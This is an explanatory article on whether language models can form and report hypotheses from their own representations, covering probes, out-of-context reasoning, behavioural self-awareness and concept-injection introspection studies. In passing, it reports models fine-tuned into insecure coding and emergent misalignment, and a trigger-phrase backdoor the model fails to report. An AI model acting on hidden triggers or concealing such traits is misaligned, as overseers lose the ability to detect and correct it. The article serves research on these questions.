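# Self-generated hypotheses in learning systems: whether a model can find patterns in its own representations and treat them as candidate truths

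## What is a self-generated hypothesis?

A self-generated hypothesis is an explicit claim that comes from a trained model's own representations or outputs, not from a person or label. Most of these models are neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A language model, for example, trains by predicting the next word across an enormous amount of text, and in doing so picks up regularities such as which bridge is orange and which drugs appear alongside which diseases. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that engineers choose how such a model learns but not what it learns.

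Some of these regularities may be facts that nobody has stated, while others will be quirks of the data. The model itself, or a program run on its internals, could turn a regularity into a candidate truth, which is a sentence that somebody can check but nobody has yet.

### Weights, activations and probes

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds the results, and passes a new list to the next layer. Training sets the weights through many small adjustments, each of which slightly reduces the model's prediction errors, and afterwards they normally stay fixed. The list of numbers a layer computes for a particular input is the activation for that input. The weights hold what the model has learned in general, while the activations change with every new piece of text. A representation, the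 way a model encodes information internally, involves both.

An activation made of two numbers can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the same geometry applies. A direction is an arrow in that space, and how far a point lies along the arrow can indicate how strongly the model represents something. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) give the example of a "furriness" direction, along which texts about cats produce activations that lie far out. They caution that this distance doesn't always measure an amount. Distance along a loudness direction may well track how loud something is, but a Mount Everest direction has no such amount to track, so the distance reflects only how strongly the text evokes the mountain.

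Directions are more useful to examine than individual numbers, probably because a model has more things to represent than it has numbers in a layer. It can fit them in by giving them directions that overlap a little. The overlap causes some interference, so a strong signal along one direction leaks faintly into others.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that a claim about a direction is well defined only relative to a specific model, a place inside it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. "The model has a direction for truth" is therefore shorthand for a narrower claim that specifies all four.

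A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads a property off a model's activations. The concept of a "linear classifier probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Suppose a layer produces just two numbers, and a researcher wants to know whether the model is representing bread. The researcher collects some texts that involve bread and some that don't, records the activation for each, and fits a formula that separates the two groups. Say the fit comes out as

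score = 2 × (first number) − 1 × (second number) − 3

with a score above zero meaning "bread". A new sentence about toast produces the activation (3, 1). Its score is 6 − 1 − 3 = 2, so the probe's answer is yes. A sentence about tyres produces (1, 2), which scores 2 − 2 − 3 = −3, a no. The arrow (2, −1) is the bread direction, as far as this probe is concerned. A standard formula, the logistic function, converts the two scores into probabilities of about 88% and 5%.

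The researcher has learned from the score of 2 that the activation contains information about bread, or at least about something associated with bread, such as breakfast. The score doesn't establish that the model uses this information. Barez and colleagues note that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. They also recommend fitting the same probe to randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels means little.

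Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires an intervention. One method is to subtract the activation's component along the probe's direction, then run the rest of the model. In the example, removing the bread direction from (3, 1) leaves (1, 2), the same point as the tyre sentence. If the model stops completing the toast sentence with butter and jam, the information contributed to that completion. If nothing changes, the test shows little, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. For these reasons, Barez and colleagues see probes as most useful for generating hypotheses, which interventions can then test.

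A pattern found by a probe fitted to labelled examples is only partly self-generated, because a person chose the concept to look for, such as bread, and the model contributes only the classification of new texts. Methods come closer to the definition when they drop the labels and search for a direction in the model's representations that behaves as truth should.

### From pattern to accepted claim

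Imagine a model trained on measurements of many thousands of materials. A self-generated hypothesis about one of them would go through four steps.

1. A pattern is present in the representation. Materials that conduct electricity well have activations close to one another, and among them sits a material whose conductivity nobody has measured.
2. The model, or a program that reads it, makes the pattern into an explicit claim: "this material conducts well".
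3. Somebody checks the claim, for instance by making a sample and running a current through it.
4. People accept the claim, or engineers train a model on it as if it were a known answer.

Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. A pattern can be present but impossible to put into words. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that are stable, reusable units of information inside a network but have no natural human description. When a description is available, it may be wrong. A direction that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge could represent that bridge, bridges in general or famous landmarks, and telling these apart requires further tests on inputs that fit some of these descriptions but not others.

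Most of the problems arise when the claim is checked. External verification means a test whose result doesn't depend on the model's own assessment, such as a proof checker, running code, an answer known to be correct from an outside source, or an experiment. If the system that proposed a claim also judges it, the claim can gain support without anyone having learned anything about the material. This is self-confirmation, and it gets worse at the last step, when the model is trained on the claim, because the claim is then stored in the weights and can be mistaken for a pattern that was already there.

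### Claims about the model and claims about the world

"I am representing the word bread" and "this material conducts well" are claims about different things, even though they look similar and a researcher might extract both from activations with the same tools. Activations settle whether a model is representing bread, but not whether a material conducts.

Beckmann and Queloz recount a case in which a claim about a model's representations was true but the corresponding claim about the world was false. Researchers had found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. They then set that feature to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the unaltered model had answered that it was an AI and had none. The altered model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." The claim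 "this model is representing the Golden Gate Bridge very strongly" was true, and anyone with access to the activations could have confirmed it. The claim that the speaker was a suspension bridge in California was false, even though nothing in the activations had been misread.

*Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (Lombrozo, 2024) describes a child who checks inside a shoe before putting it on, in imitation of others. Asked why, the child suggests there might be spiders. This is wrong as an account of the child's own motive, but it may correctly explain why people in that community check their shoes, and the child may have learned something by saying it.

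The two kinds of claim can vary independently, so each needs its own evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about scientific models. When researchers train a network on data from some field and examine its internals to find out how it makes its predictions, they learn about the network. It may predict well while relying on representations quite unlike the processes that produced the data, so a mechanism found inside it is at first only a source of hypotheses about the field. Finding out whether the mechanism exists outside the network takes new datasets, experiments or measurements, independent of the model where possible.

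Better tools for reading models will make claims about the models more secure, but on their own they probably won't add to the support that the training data and the model's inferences already give to the corresponding claims about materials or diseases.

### Where the claims come from

The most direct way to get a claim from a language model is to ask for one. This was easy with older systems such as MYCIN, a rule-based medical program of the 1970s, which could explain a conclusion by displaying the rule it had just executed. A language model has no such rule to display, and its answer about itself is more predicted text, though that answer might still draw on the internal state it describes. Barez and colleagues use the term "privileged access hypothesis" for the idea that a suitably prompted model can access internal variables that an outsider couldn't reliably recover from its behaviour.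 They conclude that such access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. The alternative is confabulation, a fluent report about an internal state that is not derived from that state but can read the same to an outsider as one that is.

Another program can read the claim off the activations instead. A probe does this for a property fixed in advance, while other methods, such as Patchscopes, produce free text. Patchscopes copies an activation into a prompt of simple repetitions ("cat" followed by "cat", "hello" followed by "hello"), so that the natural continuation is a word for whatever the activation contains. Any such reading is first a claim about the model. Even a probe that outputs "this statement is true" has only measured something about how the model represents the statement.

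A claim can also come from agreement among the model's outputs, without examining its internals. One method asks the model the same question forty times and keeps the most frequent answer. Another asks many related questions and keeps the most coherent set of answers, judged by how well they fit together logically and how well the model predicts each answer from the others. The resulting claims are about whatever the questions were about, usually the world. These methods can work even though nobody supplies a correct answer. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that the supervision is already in the pretrained model, because its expectations approximate the process that generated its data and the search for coherent answers draws on them. The strength of the agreement as evidence depends heavily on whether the model's errors all tend in the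 same direction.

### New conclusions from old data

All this assumes that a model trained on a fixed body of data can arrive at something it hadn't already concluded. There is a theorem that seems to forbid it. The data processing inequality, as *Information theory and adaptation* (2010) states it, says that transforming measured data can't produce new information about the thing measured. Write X for the world, Y for the data collected about it and Z for anything computed from the data alone. Then

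I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. However long a model computes, Z never reveals more about X than Y did.

People often reach new conclusions just by thinking. In *Learning by Thinking in Science and in Everyday Life*, Lombrozo gives the example of someone who knows that today is Wednesday, and knows to avoid a certain campus car park on Wednesdays, but hasn't realised that they should avoid it today. Putting the two facts together requires no new observation, but it gives the driver something new to act on. Lombrozo distinguishes this from the more familiar ways of learning, by observing something or being told it. She explains that the same information can be more or less accessible depending on its form. For example, rewriting a Roman numeral in Arabic digits lets one see at a glance whether the number is even.

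*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a point about information theory. The classical measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power who can see every consequence of the data at once, which no real observer can. The paper's example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, given only the rules and no human games. The rules fit on a page, and in the classical sense they already contained every good opening. But for anyone with finite time, the megabytes of weights that training produced held a great deal that the page didn't. The theorem still holds, and computation can create structure that a limited observer can use.

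Finzi and colleagues also use an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. To predict the name at the end of a murder mystery, a reader has to work out the culprit from the clues. The author didn't have to do this, and may have chosen the murderer first and then written the clues. A model trained to predict text may therefore need to learn inferences that weren't used to write it, which is one reason to expect unstated conclusions in the model's representations.

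None of it guarantees truth. As Lombrozo says, deduction can lead to false conclusions from false premises, and induction can do so even from true ones. Don Swanson's work in the 1980s is a good illustration. He noticed that some medical studies reported that fish oil can make blood less viscous, while others reported abnormally viscous blood in patients with Raynaud's disease, a circulatory disorder. Neither literature cited the other, and apparently no one had suggested in print that fish oil might help these patients. In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) say that joining the two literatures was meant to draw attention to a link that might be worth investigating, not to prove it. Two years after Swanson published the idea, medical researchers reported the first clinical trial to show a benefit.

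The chess and fish oil examples differ in how much can be determined from the starting material. The rules of chess fix the outcome of best play from every position, so in principle a hypothesis found by computation can be confirmed by more computation. The two literatures were not enough to establish whether fish oil would help patients. Viscosity might have been a side effect of the disease, or the oil might have had too little effect to matter, and finding out required testing it on patients.

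## Can a model state a pattern that no one told it?

Swanson found the fish oil link by comparing two literatures. A language model can't compare its training texts this way, because it processes them a few at a time and each batch adjusts the weights only slightly. Even so, some models can state a conclusion that follows from many texts together but appears in none of them.

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues named this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning. It is inductive because the conclusion rests on many examples, and out-of-context because none of those examples is in the prompt when the model answers. In their definition, researchers generate documents that depend on a hidden value, z, without stating it, then fine-tune a model on them (train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples). They then ask the model a different kind of question, which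 it can answer well only if it has learned z. It has to answer without writing out any reasoning.

For safety reasons, the researchers wanted to know whether a model could piece together a dangerous fact about pathogens if a developer deleted that fact from the training data but left hints to it scattered through other documents.

### The unnamed city

The researchers gave Paris the codename City 50337. They wrote thousands of short questions and answers about how far City 50337 is from other cities, and in which compass direction. One example puts it 16,900 km from Sydney, another 11,800 km from Santiago. Apart from a few comparisons among the codenamed cities, every city in the examples was at least 2,000 km away, so that no close neighbour would reveal which city was hidden. The researchers also added random noise of up to 200 km to the distances so that they wouldn't match figures the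 model might have memorised.

No single example identifies Paris. The distance from Sydney puts the city on a circle around Sydney, and the distance from Santiago puts it on another circle, which crosses the first at two points. A third distance would normally show which of the two points is the city. Someone with a globe could work this out in a few minutes, but they would have all the distances in front of them.

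The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 25,225 of these examples, which covered Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, each under its own codename. Then they asked the model which city each codename stood for, with no distances in the prompt. It named the right city 56% of the time on average over ten training runs. It could also answer questions about the city behind a codename. When the researchers asked for a common food in City 50337 and took the four wrong options from neighbouring countries, the model gave the right food a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

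A model that said "Paris" to everything would sometimes be right, so the researchers also measured how often the tested model gave each city's name in reply to the other codenames. It consistently named a city more often for the correct codename than for the others. However, every prompt explained that the codenames stood for real cities, so the model only had to work out which ones.

The five cities were also favourable cases. When the hidden city was Ankara, the fine-tuned models identified it as Istanbul, even after the researchers added distances to nearby Turkish cities. The researchers attribute this error to a strong bias towards famous places left over from the original training, which is why they chose famous places for the main experiment.

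### Coins, functions and hidden bits

Four other tasks in *Connecting the Dots* have the same structure without the geography.

| Task | One training example | Later question | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | One flip of a named coin | Does this coin favour one side 70% or 80% of the time? | Every model preferred 80%, more strongly if that was true |
| Functions | One input and output of a function with a random name | What does the function compute? | Right fairly often for most simple functions, with x − 1 at about 65% and no success on x + 5 |
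| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which of these five functions could be at work? | Poor, but above the baseline |
| Parity | Whether a sum of four to six hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | What is the value of this variable? | 80% probability on the right value, against 50% for guessing |

The coins task shows that a model can combine evidence from many documents. Each document reports a single flip, and telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. For 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models, the researchers could tell which coins the model had trained on from how strongly it preferred the 80% answer. So the models had learned the difference, although they preferred the same answer whichever coins they had trained on.

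The model often answered x + 2, x + 1 or x + 3 when the function was x + 5. It had apparently learned that the function adds a small number, but not which number. The researchers couldn't explain why the model did so much better on x − 1. Recall of familiar formulas doesn't fully explain the model's successes, since in a separate run it managed functions with arbitrary constants, such as x + 883.

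The researchers also tried putting up to 200 training examples directly into GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. This worked worse on every task and essentially failed on cities, coins and parity. That makes it unlikely that a fine-tuned model waits until it is asked to recall its examples and work out the answer, and more likely that it has already learned the answer during fine-tuning. The comparison is uneven, though, because fine-tuning used up to 32,000 relevant examples and the researchers had picked the tasks to show fine-tuning's strengths.

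Treutlein and colleagues tested both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four tasks, and GPT-4 did better on all of them. On three, it was no better at the training task itself, so its advantage was in stating or using what it had learned. But on the parity task, a Llama 3 model from Meta was better at stating a variable's value than another nearly nine times its size. Treutlein and colleagues called the ability unreliable and doubted that models of the time would show it in situations that matter for safety.

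### Behaviour that no one described

"City 50337 is Paris" is a claim about where the data came from, but a model can also pick up a pattern in its own behaviour and infer a hidden fact about itself. Betley and colleagues tested this in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as always choosing the riskier bet, without ever describing it, and then asked the models about themselves. A model fine-tuned on code with security holes could state, "The code I write is insecure," an example that *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeats.

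Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reproduced three of these settings on open models. The models' answers correctly described the trained behaviour 100% of the time for risky bets and 85% for insecure code. In the third, the model plays a word game in which it has to get the other player to say a secret word without saying it first. When asked afterwards which word it had to elicit, sometimes in the form of a dictionary definition, the model was right 66% of the time for "ring" and 56% for "spring".

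A model might guess the right answer to "Do you write secure or insecure code?" because there are few possible answers. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made guessing much harder. They invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of choice (Macbeth, for instance, buys flats). For each character, they drew five random weights between −100 and +100, which set how much the character cares about things like ceiling height and floor area. Macbeth was therefore as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character, but never showed the models the weights.

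When the researchers then asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature, the answers correlated with the weights they actually used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The same models scored 0.10 and −0.01 before fine-tuning, so common sense about flats can't explain the result. Training the models to report some characters' weights raised the scores for the other characters to about 0.75.

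A model's self-descriptions can also change when later training changes its behavior. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) examines models that became broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning. These models described themselves as more harmful, and their descriptions shifted back after further training reversed the harmful behavior. The effect was strong in models fine-tuned on trivia, but weak and inconsistent in models fine-tuned on code.

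Experimenters instilled all of these traits, and models seem to know much less about the habits they already had. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured twelve models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, on nine tests of behaviour, such as dropping a correct answer when a user objects. They asked each model to predict how often it would show each behaviour in different situations. When the models saw only a description, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking the same thing about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and averaging what the other models predicted about themselves gave 0.35. This suggests that the models had only a rough theory of how AI assistants behave. The more advanced models were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour.

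The results of Plunkett and colleagues look a little more encouraging. For characters outside the fine-tuning data, the weights the models reported correlated with the ones they used at 0.46 and 0.40, even before any practice. But much of that correlation might come from sensible guesses about what such characters would want, which can't be ruled out because these weights weren't assigned at random.

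### Naming a character from its behaviour

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to the explanation that explains it best, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether a model can do this when the possible explanations are in its training data and not in the prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictional chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no samples of their replies.

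The researchers then gave the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies were in German, and asked for its name. It answered "Pangolin" at least 84% of the time, but it also gave that name 49% of the time with no conversation to go on, which makes the result less impressive. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and replies full of vowels made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini failed on all three.

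A second experiment did give some support for Axolotl. The researchers trained GPT-4o in rounds on replies with more and more words starting with vowels. A model already trained on the descriptions reached 50% such words after four rounds, while a model without that training took seven. The first model also called itself Axolotl more often at first, then less often as training went on, even as its behaviour grew more like Axolotl's. It may simply have been forgetting its earlier training.

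Imran and colleagues offer two explanations for the successes. The model might reason in two hidden steps, from German replies to "this chatbot speaks German" and from there to "Pangolin". Or the fine-tuning might have stored the name close to the description, so that anything German also brings up the name. To distinguish between these explanations, they suggest asking which chatbot would *not* have written these replies, or whether the chatbot is named after an amphibian. A model that reasons in steps should be able to answer such questions, but storing the name close to the description wouldn't be enough to answer either.

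### Inference or association?

The same doubt applies to the other experiments. The model may work out a hypothesis, or fine-tuning may just push it towards words that go with the right answer. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for evidence inside Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They fine-tuned it with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed, and recorded what the adapter added to the activations.

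In the tasks the researchers compared, the adapter added numbers along nearly the same line every time, whether the text was a training example or an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. It was acting much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to an activation. The earlier test did the opposite, removing the bread direction from an activation. For a model fine-tuned to choose safe bets, the words that the vector promoted most included "cautious", "lowering" and Chinese for "reduce", though the unrelated word "clarinet" ranked tenth. Steering vectors trained from scratch, with no adapter, performed as well as the adapters or better on the risk, city and function tasks.

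Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represents the relevant concept and uses it for many purposes, so when fine-tuning finds a vector that points towards the concept, everything connected to the concept shifts at once. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts a finding that would fit this explanation. A model fine-tuned to give 19th-century bird names began to act more generally as if it were living in that century.

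For risky bets, this makes the modest interpretation quite plausible. The vector that makes the model more likely to gamble can also make it more likely to say "risk" when someone asks, "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes the result similarly, as a change in the probability of words such as "risky". The self-description would still be accurate and would still depend on the trained change, so it wouldn't be confabulation, but the model could produce it without examining its own behavior. Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether their models introspect, and whether a model can report a momentary internal state is a separate question.

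Some controls rule out the crudest forms of the association. Bozoukov and colleagues applied the vector that makes a model call itself risky to questions about code. Only about 20% of the answers then described the code as insecure, so the vector doesn't just make the model speak badly of itself. Random weights are harder still to explain by one general shift, since the model has to keep five separate numbers for each of 100 characters.

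Parity is a problem for any account based only on which words occur together. Half of the hidden values are 1, so sums that include a given variable are odd about half the time, whatever its value. The value makes a difference only in combination with the other variables. Wang and colleagues didn't study this task. A separate vector for each variable might be enough, but something would still have to find the right vectors.

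The inference happens during training, spread over thousands of examples. A vector that makes City 50337 behave like Paris reduces the errors on hundreds of distances at once, so the small adjustments of fine-tuning tend towards it. By the time anyone asks the question, the model needs only an association to answer it. It is less clear why training produces such a general solution. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) looks for the reason in the implicit bias of gradient descent, the standard training method's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

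A model can't always state a pattern it was trained on. When Wang and colleagues added adapters to every layer of Gemma instead of just one, the model could no longer identify the cities or functions, probably because it had overfitted the training examples. In another test, they trained it to take risks only when a trigger phrase was present. It followed this pattern almost perfectly on new examples, but it was worse than the untrained model at reporting that it had a trigger.

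If fine-tuning works by pointing to concepts the model already has, it should work best when the answer is one of those concepts, and the Ankara result suggests that it does. The x + 883 result is some evidence that the model can also assemble an answer from familiar parts, but it struggled with slightly more complex formulas such as 3x + 2. Most of these results come from models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may be able to do more.

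In all the fine-tuning experiments, the experimenters already knew the correct answers. They could tell that "Istanbul" was wrong because they knew the city was Ankara. The two cities are only about 350 km apart, and GPT-3.5's distance predictions for the five famous cities were off by 283 km on average, so without the correct answer the mistake might well have passed for a discovery. The experimenters also knew what to ask. Nobody would think to ask a model what City 50337 is unless they already suspected that the numbers described a place. When nobody knows the answer, someone has to come up with both the question and a way to check the reply.

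## Can a model report what is happening inside it?

A fine-tuned habit persists in a model's weights, while its activations change with each text it processes. When asked about its activations, a model may confabulate an answer modelled on the many descriptions of people's thoughts in its training data. Even a correct answer may be a guess based on the conversation.

Asking the model further questions doesn't help, because its replies are open to the same doubt. To check its answer, someone has to know what is in the activations before asking. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, met this requirement by putting something known into the activations.

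### Concept injection

Concept injection means adding the vector for a known concept to a model's activations and asking the model whether it notices anything. To get a vector for bread, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the activation at one layer just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread", leaving a vector mostly specific to bread.

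In the earlier two-number example, the activation for the tyre sentence is (1, 2). Adding the bread direction, (2, −1), gives (3, 1), the activation for the toast sentence. The text is still about tyres, but the later layers receive the numbers they would normally get for toast. Multiplying the bread direction by a larger number, called the injection strength, moves the activation further in that direction.

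The prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's network and will do so on half of the trials. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The text is the same on every trial, so the model can't tell from it whether a thought has been injected.

Lindsey counts a report as introspective awareness only if it meets four criteria.

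| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | A model claims knowledge it doesn't have |
| Grounding | The description would change if the internal state changed | A model correctly calls itself a "transformer-based language model", but only because training taught it to |
| Internality | The model doesn't infer the state from its own earlier output | After several sentences about bread, a model remarks that it seems obsessed with bread |
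| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the state before describing it | An injection makes "love" the likeliest next word, so a sentence beginning "I am thinking about" ends with "love" |

Concept injection tests grounding directly because the experimenter changes the model's internal state and observes how its report changes. To test internality, Lindsey counted only replies that reported an injection before mentioning the concept. The last criterion is the hardest to test, and Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for it. Pushing a model towards the word "bread" can easily make it complete "I am thinking about" with "bread", but doesn't obviously change its answer from "no" to "yes" when it is asked whether anything unusual is happening.

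### How often it works

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, two Anthropic models from 2025, performed best. At the best layer and strength, they detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time. Anthropic's released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts best when they were injected about two-thirds of the way through the model. When an injection was weak, the model usually denied that there was one, even if the concept had affected its reply. After an injection of "ocean", it answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When an injection was too strong, the concept dominated the reply. "Vegetables" produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me", and still stronger injections produced garbled text. When the injection was in a later layer, the model sometimes reported it only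 after writing the word, which fails the internality criterion.

The model did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It also depended heavily on being told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection.

In another experiment, Lindsey asked the model what word came to mind as it read an unrelated sentence, but wrote the reply, "bread", for it. The model normally called the word an accident when asked whether it had meant to say it. When Lindsey injected the bread vector into the activations for the earlier sentence, the model was more likely to call the word intentional, and it made up a reason for thinking of bread. Injecting the vector after the reply didn't have this effect, so the model's answer depended on its earlier activations. The answer was still false, because Lindsey had chosen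 the word, so a model can base a report on its internal state and still misinterpret that state.

### An injection that has already gone

In Lindsey's main experiment, the injections continued while the model answered, so they could have shaped the wording of the reply. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first exchange of a conversation, then removed it before asking the question. Because they had fixed the conversation's text in advance, the only remaining trace of the injection was in the intermediate results the model stores for text it has already processed.

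At first the model seemed to detect nothing, since an injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added to the prompt a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

The researchers also used the logit lens, a method that converts the activation at an earlier layer into word probabilities as if it came from the last layer. In some conditions the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layer 60 of 64 and then dropped sharply in the last few layers, so the model computed something close to the right answer but mostly did not output it.

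The effect of the prompt is harder to explain. The researchers tried 24 combinations of question and background document, and accuracy ranged from about chance to 84%. The best combination was meaningless filler text followed by a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%. A detection rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a low rate doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

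The late-layer predictions also contained some information about which concept had been injected. The researchers gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and asked for the number of the injected one. Telling nine equally likely concepts apart takes 3.17 bits, and the late-layer predictions contained up to 1.66. They identified "programming" almost every time, but never "cats" or "bread".

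### Detecting without identifying

Noticing an injection and naming its content are partly separate abilities. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's main experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%. Neither gave a false alarm in control trials (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). Neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer.

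The wrong guesses had little to do with what the researchers had injected. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common mistake, at 21.3%. Qwen's other guesses also leaned towards concrete, pleasant things. If the models had partial access to the injected content, we would expect more near misses, such as "flour" for "bread".

Three further experiments separated detecting from naming:

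- Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the injected word, such as "Bread". This improved naming more than detection at every layer.
- They stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply. Detection hardly changed, but with injections in the middle and later layers Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often.
- They counted how many words passed before Qwen gave its guess. Wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words, while right ones came later, after about 43 words for injections at layer 35.

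They propose that the model detects something unusual without identifying what it is. It then either gives a default guess or, if the injection keeps pushing it towards the right word, eventually says that word. They compare this to an influential account of human introspection by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, in which people make up reasons for their behaviour after the fact.

The nine-concept result seems to count against this, because information about the concept remained after the injection ended. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the effects of an injection can persist without the model recognising them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their experiment doesn't rule this out.

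Better evidence for some access to content comes from models that process both images and text. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B gave the exact injected word in 31% of trials when asked about injected thoughts, but in only 3% when asked for the first word that came to mind. The injection was the same under both questions, so a constant push towards the word doesn't explain the difference alone, although one question may leave more room for an unexpected word. Of the six models tested, only Gemma named the word more often when asked about injected thoughts. Another, Qwen3-VL-8B, reported 61% of injections but named the injected word for only 3%.

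### The circuits behind the answer

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces the detection of disturbances through the layers of Gemma 3 27B. It describes two kinds of feature (a small component of the model's computation that responds to a particular pattern). "Gate" features are active when the model is undisturbed, and they promote the answer "no". "Evidence carriers" sit in earlier layers and respond to disturbances in particular directions. Each of the hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers has little effect, but together they can suppress the gates and change the answer to "yes".

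Interventions support this account. Resetting the most important gates to their normal values during an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their disturbed values into a run without an injection made the model report one up to 25% of the time. Naming the injected concept relied mostly on other, later parts of the model. When the researchers supplied the "yes" and asked only for the concept, resetting the gates lowered the success rate less, from 57.7% to 46.2%.

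The gates seem to develop after pretraining. Gemma's base version, trained only to predict text, reported injections about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another model with public snapshots from each training stage, reliable detection first appeared after the stage that teaches the model to prefer one answer over another. Some later training also seems to hide the ability. Removing the direction associated with refusing requests raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Training a single added vector raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts, with no extra false alarms.

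In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed a model ten labelled words and injected a vector at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected word, or "none", rather than name a concept. Its answer had to be the first word of its output, so it had no earlier output to infer the answer from.

| Model | Right word after an injection | "None" without an injection |
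|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten words would be right 10% of the time. These averages are for concepts the researchers selected because the models located them well, and the results behind them vary widely. With digit labels in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection.

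Zou and colleagues found that some of the models' attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, were responsible. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers affects whether the model reports a position at all, and one or two heads in a later layer help select the position. The researchers combined the middle-layer heads' outputs from an injection at one word with the later heads' outputs from an injection at another. The models then named the word from the later heads' injection in about 38–40% of trials and the other word in 3–5%.

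### Other explanations

An injection might make "yes" a more likely answer to any question. Lindsey tested this by asking Claude unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and the injections produced no extra "yes" answers. Smaller models do worse on this control. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) concludes that a general shift towards "yes" makes the detection question unreliable for the small open models it studies.

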